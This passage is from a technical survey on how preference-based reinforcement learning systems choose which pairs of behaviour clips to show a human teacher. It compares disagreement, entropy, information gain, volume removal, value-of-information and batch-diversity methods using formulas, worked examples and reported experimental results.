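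Some measurements fit the prediction about returns. Mu and colleagues measured the share of the disagreement rule's queries that came from trajectories whose returns differed by at least 30 percent of the recent average. It was 33 percent on Cheetah-run, 24 percent on Walker-run, 36 percent on Quadruped-walk and 25 percent on Quadruped-run. They give no corresponding figures for random pairs, so it is unclear how much of the closeness in returns is due to the rule. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy both produced more ties than the other rules on B-Pref's Quadruped task with the teacher that declares ties.

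Those two rules also led to the highest returns in that experiment, so close pairs are not necessarily bad questions. A tie label trains the model to bring the two totals together, and Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. Close pairs are a problem when a teacher guesses instead of declaring a tie, as people may do when clips are hard to tell apart.

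### What disagreement misses

The score can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose the robot is upright in every labelled clip of fast movement. All three models may learn to reward speed, and would then give a higher reward to a robot sliding quickly on its back than to one walking slowly. The variance for that pair is close to zero, so the system won't select it for labelling. Because the policy is trained to maximise the learned reward, it may well start sliding. Random queries would then include some sliding clips, but the disagreement rule would still skip them.

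Choosing pairs by disagreement can also contribute to the query-policy misalignment that Hu and colleagues describe. Networks trained on the same labels tend to differ most on inputs unlike the labeled ones, so a clip of a robot tumbling in a way no sensible policy would repeat can score highly.

High scores can also reflect incidental features of the clips. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the language model responses with the highest disagreement may simply be longer or more likely to hit the length limit. Its remedy is a control group of examples with the same distribution of initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement. A similar control for robot tasks would use pairs with the same predicted reward gaps as the selected pairs. If the agent learned just as much from the control pairs, the benefit would come from asking about close pairs, and training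 an ensemble to find them would be unnecessary.

A query can improve the reward model and still leave the policy unchanged. Suppose the reward models disagree about whether falling forwards is worse than falling backwards. The answer would correct the reward model, but an agent that has learned to stay upright would behave the same either way. The ideal score would measure how much training on the answer would improve the agent, which Lee and colleagues call the expected value of information. Computing it is infeasible because it requires predicting everything the retrained agent might do, for each candidate pair and each possible answer. Christiano and colleagues would also have preferred such a score and describe disagreement as a crude approximation.

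Shin and colleagues found an extreme case of this gap between reward and policy when they trained agents only on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. On one Hopper dataset, an agent scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with every reward set to the same constant. The training algorithm partly imitates the recorded behaviour, and on this dataset imitation was enough to reach that score, so no choice of queries could have helped much. An agent that learns by trial and error depends far more on its reward, but how much a better reward model helps will still vary from task to task.

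Nabail and colleagues try to narrow the gap in UBP2 by adding predicted reward to the score. They rank pairs by the average predicted probability that the first clip is better plus the standard deviation of that probability across the ensemble. The three example pairs then score 0.83 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.94 for C. C now ranks first because the models all expect its first clip to win, even though they hardly disagree about the pair. The score also depends on the order of the clips, so swapping C's two clips would lower its score to 0.14. And a clip can be likely to win its pair without having a high reward, so the score is an imprecise way to find high-reward behaviour.

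### How many models to train

Predictions from three reward models give a poor estimate of variance. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimate would have a standard error of 100 percent of the true variance with three models, 58 percent with seven and 37 percent with 16. The system then picks the highest-scoring pairs from a large pool, so it picks some pairs whose scores are high by chance. A larger pool makes this worse because it contains more such pairs.

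Scoring a pair by the models' votes can miss disagreement when the ensemble is small. If the reward models that fit the labels are evenly split over which clip is better, three models drawn at random will still all agree 25 percent of the time, and the pair will score zero. Seven models will all agree less than 2 percent of the time. If only a fifth of the models that fit the labels dissent, three models miss the disagreement 52 percent of the time and 16 miss it 3 percent of the time.

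There is little experimental evidence on ensemble size. On a Hopper dataset, Shin and colleagues selected queries by disagreement among 3, 7 and 14 models, and the trained agents scored 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100 respectively. Each score is based on only three runs, so the gain from three models to seven is suggestive at best. They used seven models in their main experiments and noted that 14 took much longer to train.

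Dropout is an alternative to an ensemble that needs less computation. The system randomly switches off some of a single network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this with different units to get a spread of predictions. Shin and colleagues tested both approaches on five tasks where the reward clearly mattered, and ensemble disagreement gave better agents on all five. In one maze, agents trained using an ensemble reached 86 percent of the score obtained with the true reward, while those trained using dropout reached 53 percent. But when the researchers trained the policy with another algorithm, dropout generally did better. They suspect that the query rule and the policy algorithm interact in complicated ways. A ranking of query rules may therefore hold only for the algorithm used to test them.

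### Keeping the models different

An ensemble is informative only if its models can make different predictions. Christiano and colleagues encourage this by resampling the labels for each model. Each resampled set leaves out about 37 percent of the original labels, so with 700 labels each model trains on roughly 440 distinct ones. This makes the models differ more but gives each one less to learn from, a real drawback when labels are scarce. Shin and colleagues found that different random starting weights alone produced enough variety.

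Giving models different starting weights helps less when the models share most of their training. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles to predict which of two text summaries a person would prefer. Every member was a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer. They trained the whole network on human comparisons, with each comparison randomly weighted 0 or 2 for each member. To choose each query, they drew 16 comparisons and chose the one where the members' predictions had the highest variance. After 4,096 labels, the models were no more accurate than models trained on random comparisons.

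To find out why, Gleave and Irving tested the disagreement scores directly. They trained a reference model on the full set of human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth and used it to generate labels for new ensembles. They could then measure the exact error of each prediction and check whether the ensemble disagreed more where it was more wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was weak, at 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 percent of the variation in error. Resampling the labels made no significant difference.

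They suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. That similarity would make their disagreement understate their error. Suppose the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected variance across the ensemble is then $1-\rho$ times the true error variance, or a tenth of it when $\rho = 0.9$. Extra members make the estimate more stable but cannot reveal the error they share. If the correlation were the same for every pair of clips, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. The ranking goes wrong when the members share more of their errors on some pairs than on others.

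Gleave and Irving mention another possible reason for the failure. The comparisons in their dataset may all have been about equally informative, in which case even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not have helped. Their result doesn't transfer directly to simulated robots, because the reward models there usually start from random weights. Those models still share their labels, inputs and architecture, though. An ensemble built on a single pretrained vision network would probably have the same problem as the language models.

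*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual three reward models but, before each round of queries, also trains them on all the stored experience to predict the next state. Their scores for the pairs therefore reflect the environment's dynamics as well as the labels. On Walker-walk with 50 labels, the extra training raised the average return over training from 21 to 66 percent of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved. Both versions selected queries by disagreement, so the gain may come entirely from a better reward model rather than better queries.

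Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several separate language models, which would take a lot of compute. *AERO* uses a method that takes less, penalizing each ensemble member more the further its weights move from their random starting values. Christiano and colleagues use the ordinary penalty on large weights, which pulls every member towards zero. Because the starting values in *AERO* differ between members, its penalty keeps the members different wherever the labels don't force them to agree.

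## Scoring pairs by expected information

A teacher's answer can be hard to predict because the system may not yet know what the teacher wants, or because the clips may be so evenly matched that even a teacher with settled preferences answers almost at random. Labels can reduce the first kind of uncertainty, which is about the reward function (epistemic), but not the second, which comes from noise in the answers (aleatoric). A label on a pair that the teacher answers purely at random therefore teaches the system nothing. Information gain estimates how much an answer would teach the system by subtracting the expected noise from the total uncertainty.

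### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the first clip wins with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9 and 0 for a certain outcome. The simplest score based on it, and PEBBLE's default, is predictive entropy, $H(\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the ensemble's average prediction. This score combines the ensemble's ignorance of the human's preferences with the noise in the human's answers.

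To separate them, take the entropy of each model's own prediction. If that model's rewards were exactly right, the only remaining uncertainty would be the noise in the answer. The average over the $M$ models is therefore the expected noise, and subtracting it leaves the information gain:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

For the three made-up pairs that illustrated disagreement, the scores in bits are:

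| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Pairs A and B have the same entropy, but only an answer about A would help decide between the models. Information gain therefore ranks A far above B.

The expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function is the same number. Suppose the three models start out equally credible, so the uncertainty about which is right is 1.58 bits. If the teacher picks the first clip of A, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's credibility by the probability it gave to that answer. After rescaling, the credibilities are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the uncertainty is 1.23 bits. The opposite answer reverses the order of the credibilities and leaves the same uncertainty, so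 the expected reduction is 0.35 bits. In practice, systems use the formula based on answers because the entropy of a two-way answer is easy to compute, while the entropy of the reward function is very hard to compute for a neural network with thousands of weights.

Variance ranks these three pairs in the same order, but the two scores can conflict. For example, the models might predict (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) for one pair and (0.99, 0.95, 0.85) for another. The first pair has about twice the variance, 0.0067 against 0.0035, but only half the information gain, 0.019 bits against 0.040. On the second pair, the teacher will probably give the answer all the models expect, but the opposite answer would be very informative because one model gave it a probability of 15 percent and another only 1 percent.

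That advantage depends on the assumed noise. If the teacher answers at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, some surprising answers are mistakes. The lopsided pair's information gain then halves to 0.020 bits, while the balanced pair's falls less, to 0.016 bits.

Information gain also favours close pairs less strongly than disagreement does. When the models' predictions are similar,

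$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2 \ln 2 \;\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}.$$

For small errors, dividing by $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ cuts the 31-fold difference in variance between reward gaps of 0 and 3 to a 5.5-fold one.

Like disagreement, information gain is zero when all the models predict 0.5 out of shared ignorance, which the formula treats as noise.

### Volume removal and the identical-clips problem

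Before information gain became common in this field, a popular rule was volume removal, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* to learn how a person would like an autonomous car to drive. Their system generated the two trajectories in each question instead of picking them from stored behaviour. It kept a weight for each possible reward function, and each answer reduced the weights of the functions under which that answer was unlikely. The rule selects the question that should remove the most total weight, or volume. In a driving simulation, this method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

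The rule aims to halve the possibilities with every question. But it has a serious flaw, identified by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) in *Asking Easy Questions*: it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. Every reward function gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer halves every weight. This removes half the volume, the most any two-way question can remove on average, but the system learns nothing because the weights keep the same proportions.

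The algebra shows how far the problem extends. If the total weight starts at 1, it falls to $\bar{p}$ when the teacher picks the first clip and to $1-\bar{p}$ otherwise. The expected volume removed is

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) + (1-\bar{p})\bar{p} = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}).$$

The volume removal score depends only on the average prediction, so for two-way questions it ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy. A and B both get the maximum score of 0.5.

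Volume removal can also choose pairs of clips that are nearly identical. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be best. Using volume removal, it would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. A perfectly accurate answer would rule out half the range, but no one could see the difference.

One suggested explanation for why volume removal worked in practice is that the optimiser usually missed the best-scoring question and settled on a lower-scoring one, which was often more informative. Letting the teacher answer "about equal" also prevents identical clips from getting the top score.

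Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features, and simulated teachers with 100 different sets of weights answered with Bradley-Terry noise. Information gain recovered the weights faster on every task, with or without the "about equal" option. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper that combines comparisons with demonstrations, reports the same advantage on the same four tasks.

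Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. They asked each participant 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. But the experiment compared information gain with a rule that has a known flaw, so we can't tell from it how much information gain would improve on random questions for people.

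### Approximating the range of possible rewards

The formula requires a posterior, a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the labels so far. If the reward function has only a few feature weights, a computer can draw thousands of samples from this distribution. Direct sampling isn't possible with a neural network, so the posterior has to be approximated, and the scores can only be as good as the approximation.

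Ensembles and dropout both approximate the posterior with a sample of networks. Shin and colleagues compared the two using disagreement and also tested each with information gain. The table covers the same five tasks. A score of 100 equals the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 equals that of a random policy.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, information gain |
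|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah | 96 | 114 | 101 | 92 |
| Traffic merging | 110 | 89 | 92 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 65 |

With an ensemble, disagreement beat information gain on three of the five tasks. Information gain has the higher average only because of the kitchen task, where the raw scores are so low (0.3 with the true reward) that small differences look large. Each figure is the mean of three runs. The teacher in these tests never made a mistake. This may explain the result, since the main advantage of information gain is that it allows for noise.

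A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. It gives an estimated reward and a measure of uncertainty that grows with distance from labelled behaviour. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) used one in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* because a weighted sum of features is too rigid for many tasks and more flexible models usually need far more data. The method works best with a small number of well-chosen features, because similarity is harder to define for raw images or long lists of joint angles.

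Zhou and Biyik (2026) use a more principled posterior for neural networks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their method, PreferenceEKF, adapts the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track something they can't observe directly, such as an aircraft's exact position, from a stream of noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the network's weights, and each label is a measurement.

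A Kalman filter has to store how the uncertainty about each weight relates to that about every other. Even the small networks in this study have roughly 5,000 weights, which would mean about 25 million entries. PreferenceEKF avoids this by letting the weights vary only along 200 directions, which takes 40,000 entries. It works as follows:

1. Train a network briefly on eight labelled pairs and save its weights at 200 points along the way.
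2. Extract 200 directions from these snapshots and place a normal distribution over movements along them.
3. Draw 100 networks from this distribution, use them to compute the information gain of the candidate pairs, and show the teacher the best one.
4. Compare the answer with the predicted probability. Shift the distribution in proportion to the error, and narrow it in the directions the answer was informative about.
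5. Return to step 3. The filter has already absorbed the old labels, so it needs only the newest one.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, with 60 queries after the first eight labels. Simulated teachers gave the wrong answer roughly 5 to 15 percent of the time. Zhou and Biyik compared the method with alternatives including the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, and last-layer sampling, which trains the whole network but tries different weights only for its final layer. They also ran each method with random queries. They measured how well each method predicted the answers to 3,000 other pairs, averaged over the course of learning.

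| Method | Gain from choosing queries by information gain | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | -0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |

PreferenceEKF tied with last-layer sampling for the best predictions of answers, but choosing its queries added almost nothing. The ensemble gained the most from careful selection, but these figures imply that it still scored about 0.04 below PreferenceEKF with random queries. In this experiment, improving how the model learned from labels helped more than improving how queries were chosen. PreferenceEKF was also fast, averaging 12 minutes per run compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling.

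PreferenceEKF stayed ahead when every method used five networks, so its advantage didn't come only from drawing more of them. In a smaller test with three runs per setting, enlarging the ensemble from 5 to 75 networks barely improved the ensemble's predictions.

Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with other scores. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Theory predicts this order for noisy answers, and it differs from what Shin and colleagues found with a perfect teacher. For PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, choosing queries by disagreement or entropy gave no advantage over choosing them at random.

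Two further results limit the method's usefulness for now. When crowdworkers supplied the labels, no method did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labellers had different preferences, whereas a single normal distribution assumes one underlying preference. When they trained agents on the learned rewards, all the methods produced about equally good behaviour, despite the clear differences in prediction. The agents learned from fixed datasets, where the reward often makes little difference.

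### Asking only what would change behaviour

Information gain, like disagreement, can favour questions whose answers wouldn't change what the agent does. Value of information counts only improvements in the agent's expected return. Let $G(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ and $a$ the teacher's answer to query $q$. Then

$$V(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid a] \;-\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)].$$

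The sum is the expected return if the agent hears the answer and then picks the best policy. The last term is the expected return if the agent picks the best policy without asking.

Suppose a robot can walk or run. Walking has a reward of 4, and running is equally likely to have a reward of 6 or 2, depending on the teacher's taste. If the robot doesn't ask, its expected reward is 4 whichever it chooses. If a question reveals the teacher's taste, the robot will either run for a reward of 6 or walk for 4. The average is 5, so the question raises the expected reward by 1. A question about which way of falling is worse could also provide one bit of information, but it is worth nothing if the robot will stay upright whatever the answer.

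*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this idea to an agent that incurs a penalty to see the reward for an action. It estimates the value of seeing the reward by comparing the returns of an agent that knows it and one that doesn't. If every route passes through a state, the reward there can't affect the choice of route, so seeing it isn't worth the penalty. Information gain would still score that state above zero as long as its reward was uncertain.

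Computing this exactly for preference queries is infeasible, but it can be approximated. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) considers only the present decision. It compares two actions in the agent's current state and estimates how much the answer would raise the value of the best action there. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead limits the set of policies. It samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far, finds a nearly optimal policy for each, and selects the query that best distinguishes the returns of these policies. Solving a reinforcement learning problem for each sampled reward function can still take hours for a simulated robot, while scoring pairs with an ensemble takes seconds.

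The same reasoning can determine whether to ask anything. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), which concerns product recommendation, suggests using value of information to decide when to stop asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to an assistant that can act or ask a question. The estimated value of acting accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake afterwards, so a question is worth less when mistakes are easy to correct.

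Bıyık and colleagues derive a simpler stopping rule from information gain. The designer sets the minimum information each question must provide, based for instance on how much of the teacher's time it takes, and the system stops when no question is expected to reach its minimum. They prove that this rule is optimal. Earlier answers can only reduce what later ones are expected to add, so if no question is worth asking now, no later series of questions will be either. But the proof assumes a fixed set of possible questions. An agent in training keeps producing new behaviour, so a valuable question can appear after the system has stopped asking. The designer also has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the teacher's time is worth.

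### Favouring clips that look good

Adding predicted reward to the score focuses queries on behaviour that matters with much less computation. UBP2, the method of Nabail and colleagues, does this by scoring each pair as the first clip's average predicted chance of winning plus the standard deviation of that prediction. The agent's planning favours uncertainty too, a strategy known as optimism.

The argument for optimism is that a policy trained on a learned reward moves towards whatever the reward model rates highly. Labels on highly rated clips can correct inflated ratings early, so that the agent doesn't keep pursuing behaviour the teacher dislikes, and can reinforce the behaviour when the ratings are right. Uncertainty about clips that every model rates poorly matters less because the agent will avoid that behaviour anyway.

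On ten Meta-World tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 labels, UBP2 averaged a 76.1 percent success rate over training. A version without the optimistic components averaged 62.6 percent, and two earlier methods that don't learn a model of the environment averaged 60.8 and 61.6 percent. Because these averages include early training, they reflect how quickly each method learned as well as how well it performed at the end.

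Nabail and colleagues also switched off the optimistic choice of queries while keeping the optimistic planning. The average fell to 69.3, so the query rule accounts for about half of the gain over the plain version. The rule helped on all ten tasks, but more than a third of the total improvement came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole. Success on that task fell from 36 to 11 percent without the rule, and results varied a lot between runs. In a separate test on some of the harder tasks, the optimistic rule did better than both disagreement and entropy.

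The main objection to UBP2 is that it can favor pairs with an obvious winner, where an answer provides little information. It ranks pair C first of the three examples, although an answer would provide only 0.01 bits. But it ranks obvious pairs first only when the pool has no pairs on which the models confidently disagree. If two models are certain that the first clip wins and the third is certain that it loses, the score is 0.67 + 0.47, or 1.14, while a pair on which all the models agree can never score above 1. Pairs with such a confident minority therefore rank first whenever the pool contains them, and with three models they provide up to 0.92 bits.

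Favouring high predicted reward could also leave some errors uncorrected. If the models wrongly rate a good behaviour as poor, the agent will avoid it, and a rule that shows only promising clips will never reveal the mistake. UBP2's formula happens to protect partly against this, because only the first clip has to look promising and the second can be one that the models underrate.

The benefit may not extend far beyond the robot-arm tasks. When Nabail and colleagues trained agents from camera images, UBP2 only matched its non-optimistic version on Walker-walk. On Cheetah-run it beat that version but did worse than the methods without a model of the environment.

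## Choosing a varied batch of questions

The scores described so far rate one question at a time, but systems usually collect labels in batches. Lee and colleagues ask 50, 100 or 200 questions per feedback round in the DMControl runs of B-Pref, and the reward models stay fixed until the round ends. With batches, the teacher doesn't have to wait for the system to retrain after each answer, and several people can label at once. However, the system has to choose all the questions in a batch before it receives any of the answers, so many of them may be nearly the same.

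Near-copies are common because behaviour repeats. A robot with a settled gait takes almost the same stride hundreds of times, and reward models that disagree about one stride will disagree about the others. In the made-up example below, 16 reward models vote on five candidate pairs. Each pair has a score, which is the vote variance rescaled from 0 to 1, and a position on a map where similar questions lie close together.

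| Pair | What the clips show | Votes | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a lunge and a pause | 8 to 8 | 1.00 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | almost the same lunge and pause | 8 to 8 | 1.00 | (0.1, 0) |
| 3 | almost the same lunge and pause | 8 to 8 | 1.00 | (0, 0.2) |
| 4 | a long stride and a short one | 10 to 6 | 0.94 | (3, 0) |
| 5 | a leaning walk and an upright one | 12 to 4 | 0.75 | (0, 4) |

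Pairs 1, 2 and 3 have the three highest scores, and the same eight models rate the lunge higher in each. If the teacher never errs, the answer to pair 1 rules out eight models. The remaining eight all rank pairs 2 and 3 the same way, so those two labels add no information. Asking about pairs 1, 4 and 5 would leave 2.7 models on average, if the three splits are unrelated. If the teacher makes mistakes, the repeated questions have some value because they can expose a wrong answer.

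The ideal batch would maximise the information in all the answers together, but finding it takes far too long. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) calculate in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that finding the best 10 questions out of 200 would mean evaluating about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches. At a million batches per second, that would take about 700 years, whereas approximate methods take seconds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the intractability of finding the ideal batch as the reason few methods consider diversity.

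### Coverage, and filtering before spreading out

Lee and colleagues' coverage rule is a greedy version of the k-centre problem, which asks for $k$ points such that every other point is close to one of them. The rule joins the states of both clips into one long list of numbers and measures the straight-line distance between lists. It then builds the batch as follows:

1. Choose a starting pair.
2. For every remaining candidate, find the distance to the nearest pair already chosen.
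3. Add the candidate for which this distance is largest, and repeat until the batch is full.

Starting from pair 1, the rule adds pair 5 and then pair 4. Choosing $k$ questions from $N$ candidates requires computing about $kN$ distances, or 400,000 for 200 questions from a pool of 2,000. On the Quadruped, each list has 7,800 numbers (2 clips × 50 steps × 78 state variables), so a round needs about three billion subtractions and multiplications. In B-Pref, coverage slowed selection down and did no better than random choice.

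One weakness is the distance measure. Swapping the two clips in a question changes the list, so the measure can treat the same question as two different ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but expect it to matter little. Two clips of the same gait can also look far apart if one starts half a stride later.

Coverage also doesn't use the scores. Suppose the pool had a sixth pair at (6, 6) on which all 16 models agree. Starting from pair 1, the rule would add it first, although the answer would rule out none of them. Hybrid selection avoids this by first filtering the pool to the pairs with the highest disagreement or entropy, then running the k-centre procedure on those. Keeping 600 of 2,000 candidates would also cut the number of distances to 120,000. The designer has to decide how many pairs to keep. Keeping only as many as the batch needs gives plain uncertainty selection, and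 keeping them all gives plain coverage.

### Clusters, elimination and determinants

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) studies an easier setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. For a simulated car, these are its lane position, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles. Only the difference between the two trajectories' features affects the answer, so each question reduces to a few numbers, and questions with similar numbers really are similar.

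Their system scores 500,000 random pairs, keeps the best 200 and picks 10 of those in one of four ways:

| Method | How it picks 10 of the 200 | Extra work after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | takes the 10 highest scores | almost none |
| Medoids | groups the pairs into 10 clusters and takes the most central pair of each | up to 19,900 distances, then repeated regrouping |
| Boundary medoids | discards all pairs except the outermost ones, then clusters as above | finding the outer boundary, which is hard with many features |
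| Successive elimination | finds the two closest pairs, drops the lower-scoring one and repeats until 10 remain | 19,900 distances and 190 removals |

The central pair, or medoid, is the cluster member with the smallest average distance to the other members. Bıyık and Sadigh use it instead of the cluster's average because a pair of trajectories with exactly the average features may not exist. In the five-pair example, both the medoid method and successive elimination keep pairs 4 and 5 and one of the three copies.

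All four methods took about 4 to 6 seconds per question, so spreading the questions out adds very little time compared with scoring half a million pairs. Selecting one question at a time took 79 to 189 seconds. Much of the extra time went to computing new trajectories for every question instead of picking from a pool.

Choosing questions in batches is faster than choosing them one at a time, but it requires more labels. On a simple test system, one-at-a-time selection needed the fewest questions to learn the reward, and random selection needed the most. The batch methods fell in between, with greedy selection the worst of them. Bıyık and Sadigh also prove an upper bound on the number of questions for greedy selection and successive elimination, but the bound is ten times as large for batches of ten as for single questions. This is because the proof counts only the best question in each batch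 and assumes that the other nine provide no information. The medoid methods have no such guarantee, since they can leave out the top-scoring pair.

The 2024 paper adds a method based on determinantal point processes, probability distributions that favour varied sets. For two questions with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ at distance $d$, the value of asking both is, in the simplest setting,

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - S^2), \qquad S = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

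where $\sigma$ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. The similarity $S$ is 1 for identical questions, which makes the value zero. With $\sigma = 1$, pairs 1 and 2 of the example are worth 0.01 together and pairs 1 and 4 are worth 0.88. For larger batches, the expression becomes the determinant of a table of scores and similarities. The method adds one question at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most.

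Biyik and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks with error-free answers and 100 random reward functions per task. Every batch method needed only 3 to 4 seconds per question. The determinant method learned the reward fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination was fastest on the fifth, a lunar lander. Greedy selection ranked last overall. This is good evidence that variety within a batch helps, though only for rewards with a few known features.

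A neural reward model has no such features. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, instead describe each question by the predicted reward difference between the two clips at every step. For 50-step clips, that is 50 numbers instead of 7,800. Their method, which also favours trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce, then works in three steps:

1. Drop every pair for which all the reward models favour the same clip.
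2. Rank the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability, and keep the most uncertain.
3. Group these into clusters and ask about the pair nearest each cluster's centre.

The system adds clusters until another one would hardly make them tighter, so it asks fewer questions when the candidates are alike. Feng and colleagues report that DUO outperformed earlier methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks with the same label budget, and that each component contributed. One risk is that the clustering treats two quite different questions as identical if the reward model predicts the same rewards for both.

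### Training agents that behave differently

A rule for spreading out the questions can't make a batch more varied than the pool of clips allows. PB², a method by Driss and colleagues, trains three agents at once and makes the clips they generate more varied.

Driss and colleagues tried to get this variety from a reward ensemble by having each agent pursue a different reward model, but the models soon became so similar that the agents' paths largely overlapped. On the DMControl tasks, this version performed about as well as QPA, which has one agent and one reward model. The navigation results are less clear. With six labels, separate reward models scored -168 against -285 for QPA (closer to zero is better), so they may help when labels are very scarce, but QPA's runs varied by 160 points either way.

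PB² therefore uses one shared reward model and relies on the bonus that two of its agents receive when a classifier can tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability $q$ to the agent that produced a state, the bonus is $\log(3q)$, which is 0 at chance ($q = 1/3$) and 0.99 at $q = 0.9$. The method multiplies this bonus by 0.25 on locomotion tasks and 0.5 on navigation tasks, then adds the result to the learned reward.

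New labels change the reward, and an agent still pursuing its old bonus could drift from the task. So after each feedback round, the two agents copy the networks of the one that pursues only the learned reward, and the bonus stays off for about 5,000 steps. Performance dropped without the copying, especially late in training.

De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, had earlier used a similar idea for a robot that drives past a person to reach a goal. Here the task reward was known, and the labels only had to teach the robot how the person wanted it to drive. This made it possible to train the varied policies once, before the first question. Four copies of a trained policy continued learning with an extra term that rewarded policy $i$ for choosing different speeds and turns from the others:

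$$\frac{\kappa}{4}\left(\frac{d}{8} + \frac{1}{4}\right)\sum_{j \ne i} (a_i - a_j)^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the policy's action, $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres, and $\kappa$ sets the term's strength. The term has four times as much weight six metres from the goal as it does at the goal, so the routes spread out on the way and come together at the end. The teacher compares two complete routes with the same start, goal and obstacles.

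De Heuvel and colleagues compared this with random four-second clips from a single policy in random scenes. A simulated teacher preferred whichever route or clip stayed farther from the person. The table shows averages over ten trained policies, except in the first row.

| Source of questions | Labels | Closest distance to the person | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 1.2 m | 94% |
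| EnQuery | 15 | 3.2 m | 90% |
| Random clips | 15 | 2.5 m | 94% |
| EnQuery | 60 | 2.1 m | 92% |
| Random clips | 60 | 2.7 m | 87% |

With 15 labels, EnQuery learned the preference better. But the methods compared also differ in clip length and in whether both clips show the same scene, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) go further and train a new policy from scratch after every ten questions, because they argue that a policy which continues from the last one tends to keep its behaviour. The new policy's reward is 40 percent learned preference and 60 percent a prediction of whether a person could tell if its behaviour is better or worse than that of earlier policies. On a simulated four-legged robot, with a teacher who could judge only pairs with a large difference, removing the prediction from the reward more than tripled the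 number of questions needed. DAPPER also needed fewer questions than a single-policy method when the teacher could judge every pair, so the benefit doesn't come only from avoiding unanswerable questions.

### When variety costs more than it returns

Variety helps less as the number of labels grows. EnQuery's reward model predicted the teacher's answers better than one trained on random clips up to about 18 labels, but worse after that. EnQuery's robot also kept less distance from the person with 60 labels than with 15, which is hard to explain by a lack of variety alone.

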